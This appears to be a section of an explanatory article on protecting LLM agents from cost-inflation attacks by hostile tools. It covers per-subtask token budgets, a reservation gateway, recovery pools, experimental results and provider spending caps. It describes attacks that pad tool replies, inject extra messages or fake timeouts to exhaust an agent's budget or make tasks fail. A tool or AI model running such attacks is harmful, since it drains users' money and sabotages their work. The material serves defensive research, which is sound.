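The last two rows weaken the result. Each task ran once under each cap, and the fixed cap did much better when it ran second. Eight of the rising cap's nine wins came from tasks on which the fixed cap ran first. This is probably due to caching, because the first session had already stored some of the task's material and Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again. The same dollar budget can therefore be enough for a task or too little, depending on whether that material is still cached.

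The comparison also used only one model, Mistral Small 4. The researchers ran a second model with only the rising cap, and the agent completed 9 of 12 tasks. They then applied a fixed cap to the recordings and found that 7 of the 12 would have finished.

The experiment did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, which would presumably have let the same 22 tasks finish, since none of those sessions needed more. Checking progress should do better than that cap during an attack, when a tool that produces only padding would cost the user about $0.10 instead of $0.16. The comparison included no attacks, so it doesn't show how well the host would tell useful work from a convincing imitation.

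### A separate budget for each subtask

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues give each part of a task its own budget. They assume that a company controls the host, access to models and tools, and the database where results appear.

Before the run begins, the host loads a task graph that divides the job into subtasks and shows which must be finished before others can start. For example, the agent might have to find an order and check that the customer is entitled to a refund before issuing one. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a private completion test. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add new subtasks or change their sequence.

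When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the company's database for the expected result. A "completed" message from the model or a tool isn't enough. If the check succeeds, the host opens the next subtask and replaces the old conversation with a short summary, which it writes by fixed rules. This keeps bulky text from one subtask out of the next.

Each subtask gets one token budget, and retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. Chen and colleagues set the budget's size from harmless training runs. They found the most tokens any subtask needed in each training task, took a value near the top of those maximums, and added a correction and a 2% margin. All subtasks of the same kind of job get at least this amount, so a simple lookup has roughly the same budget as the hardest step. An attacker who controls the lookup tool can use up the tokens the lookup doesn't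 need.

A gateway inside the host reserves tokens before every model call. Suppose a subtask has 60,000 tokens left, the next input is 20,000 tokens long, and the model may write up to 16,000. The gateway reserves 36,000. If the model writes only 500, the gateway deducts 20,500 and releases the rest, which leaves 39,500. If a hostile tool then returns 75,000 tokens of padding, the next call would need 111,500 tokens, so the gateway refuses it and the model never reads the padding.

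The host keeps one ledger for the whole run, in which the total budget H always satisfies

H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃

S is the number of tokens already used, and P is the number reserved for calls in progress. A₁ is what remains in the subtask budgets, A₂ is what the host hasn't yet allocated, and A₃ is what remains in a recovery pool. Every token is counted in exactly one of these amounts, so total use can't exceed H as long as the gateway counts input correctly and the provider enforces the limit on output.

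Khan criticizes many existing gateways for counting usage only after a call, and offers a prototype in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent a program from spending the same budget twice.

The recovery pool holds 10% of the total budget. When a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary failure, the host can use the pool to try again. It first checks the database to see whether the last action took effect, which avoids a duplicate refund. It then builds a new context from verified facts and leaves out the suspect replies. A run gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the pool, so an attacker can't get more tokens by causing more interruptions.

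### What the protected agent saved and lost

Chen and colleagues compared the protected agent with an unprotected one on the same 127 customer-service tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash with each attack at full strength.

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Reduction | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | None (76% for both) |
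| One reply padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Up to four extra messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | From 57% to 43% |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | From 43% to 48% |

The protection added almost no overhead when there was no attack. It saved more when the attack had added more, removing about 96% of the increase caused by the padded reply but only about 30% of the much smaller increase caused by the timeouts. Short retries probably fit within the budgets, which the researchers had sized for the hardest subtask.

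The fall from 57% to 43% under the heaviest context attack is about 18 tasks. The changes of 3 and 5 points are four to six tasks and could easily be due to chance. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent used about 74% fewer tokens with the largest reply and about 8% fewer with four timeouts. It completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent under both the heaviest context attack and the heaviest timeout attack, so the small gain under timeouts with Qwen did not recur on DeepSeek.

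Recovery accounted for much of the protected agent's success. These figures average all strengths of each attack on Qwen.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra messages | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Padded reply | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

The host recovered 81% of the interrupted subtasks after a padded reply and 59% after false timeouts. Leaving the padding out of the new context removes the cause of the interruption, but a tool that keeps returning errors is still broken after the agent restarts.

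This design suits repetitive work with definite outcomes, because someone has to prepare the task graph and the host needs a trusted record to check each step against. The host can check a database to confirm that a refund happened, but it has no such record for whether an agent has chosen the best city for an outdoor event. Open-ended research or programming would be even harder to divide into fixed subtasks in advance.

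The budgets also depend on training runs for each model and kind of job. Under the researchers' formula, the correction requires at least 19 training tasks and fails if more than about one in twenty of them goes wrong. One of the five test domains had only three training tasks, and in another the unprotected agent failed more than half of its test tasks. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they set the budgets in those two domains.

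### How a cap can make the task fail

Without recovery, the protected agent completed 23% of tasks after a padded reply, compared with about 66% for the unprotected agent. The padding alone mainly raised costs. The budget limited those costs by stopping the agent, which made most tasks fail. Any hard cap carries this risk, because the host saves money by refusing calls that the task may need.

A spending cap also helps an attacker who wants the task to fail. Without a cap, a tool has to keep the agent busy for a long time to run up a large bill. With a cap of $0.10, the tool only has to use up whatever the task leaves unspent, which takes less padding when the cap is lower.

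The right spending cap depends on how much benign tasks vary in cost. In the sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced, no benign session cost more than $0.025, so a $0.10 cap would not have interrupted any of them. It would still have missed 18 of the 69 attacked sessions because they cost less than $0.10. The longer tasks in their later test typically cost about $0.11 without any attack, so the same cap interrupted benign work. An operator who runs both kinds of task needs a different cap for each.

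When a task runs out of money, the host can pause it and ask the user for more instead of ending it. If someone is there to approve the spending, the task can continue after a delay. The host can also reserve enough of the budget for one last model call, which in the weather task would give the user a comparison of three cities and a note that two forecasts are missing.

When many agents share a spending cap, one agent can use it up and stop the rest. Anthropic's lowest standard account tier has a monthly cap of $500, about 147 times the cost of the most expensive attacked session that Zhang and colleagues priced. If a flooded agent ran enough of these sessions to reach the cap, Anthropic would refuse calls from all the company's agents until the next month, unless the company obtained a higher limit. A separate limit for each project or developer confines the stoppage to the agents that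 caused the spending.

### Spending limits in current products

Some products only send a warning when users reach the spending limit they set. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes spend alerts, after which traffic continues, from hard limits, after which the API refuses requests. Other companies offer limits for different periods and parts of an account, as described in Anthropic's *Session budgets*, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Mistral's *Usage limits*. Docker builds budgets into its own agent.

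| Limit | What it covers | What happens when spending reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Organisation or project, monthly | OpenAI sends a notice and traffic continues |
| OpenAI, hard limit | Organisation or project, monthly | The API refuses requests with a 429 |
| Anthropic, account tier | Organisation, monthly | The API refuses requests until the next month or a higher limit |
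| Anthropic, gateway | Each developer, daily, weekly or monthly | The gateway refuses requests until the cap resets or rises |
| Anthropic, session budget | One session | The session pauses and can resume with a larger budget |
| Google, Gemini API | Project, monthly | The cap takes effect after about ten minutes |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project, monthly | Google Cloud blocks further paid use |
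| Mistral | Workspace, monthly | The API rejects requests until the next month or a higher limit |
| Docker's agent | One session | The run stops |

Even the hard limits don't stop spending at the exact amount. OpenAI warns that a little extra usage can get through, and Anthropic's session budget lets the current request finish. Google charges users for whatever they spend during its ten-minute delay. The trade publication PPC Land cites a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, the delay would cost $100. In a small test described on the blog LinuxJedi, Claude Code was asked to write an essay on a budget of $0.01. The run cost about $0.08 before ending with a budget error. Reserving the maximum cost in advance, as Chen and colleagues do with tokens, would have prevented the call that exceeded the budget.

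Users have also found that spending limits didn't work as they expected. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer set a project budget of $1, exceeded it and received only a warning email. The customer later wrote that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another customer reported that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800. According to Torii, a software vendor, OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

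A spending cap can also block requests before it is reached. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user of Google's Gemini API complained that the service had refused requests for about 15 hours when only ¥9,089 had been spent. Most of this evidence comes from individual users, but it is a good reason to test a cap with a small amount before relying on it.

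Administrators of some systems also have to choose whether to risk overspending or stop work when spending can't be checked against the limit. Anthropic's gateway records each developer's spending in a database. If the database is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through by default, but administrators can set it to block them instead.

Google Cloud sends email alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and its block stays in place until someone lifts it, IT Brief UK reports. This protects a company from a new bill at the start of the next month, but an agent can't resume on its own.

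Limits on a single run take effect much sooner than monthly ones, but the count toward them can reset to zero. Docker's agent gets a new budget with every session, and restarting the program that runs it resets the counters even if the old conversation continues. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the budget covers only the current call to the agent, and Anthropic notes that clearing the conversation resets the budget. A scheduled job that starts a new session every hour with a $0.50 budget could therefore spend $12 a day without exceeding its limit. A daily or monthly cap can prevent this.

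Each provider also sees only what its customers spend with it, as Torii points out. An agent that uses models from several companies needs a host that adds up the costs.

Most of these limits don't restrict waiting time, because an agent that waits for a slow tool spends almost nothing. Chen and colleagues limited their agents to 120 seconds for each tool call and 35 minutes for the whole run, but their false timeouts arrived immediately, so they tested neither limit. Docker's agent also has a time limit, which counts the time agents spend working but not the time the session is idle between a user's messages. A stalled tool call would presumably count as work, since the agent's turn hasn't ended.
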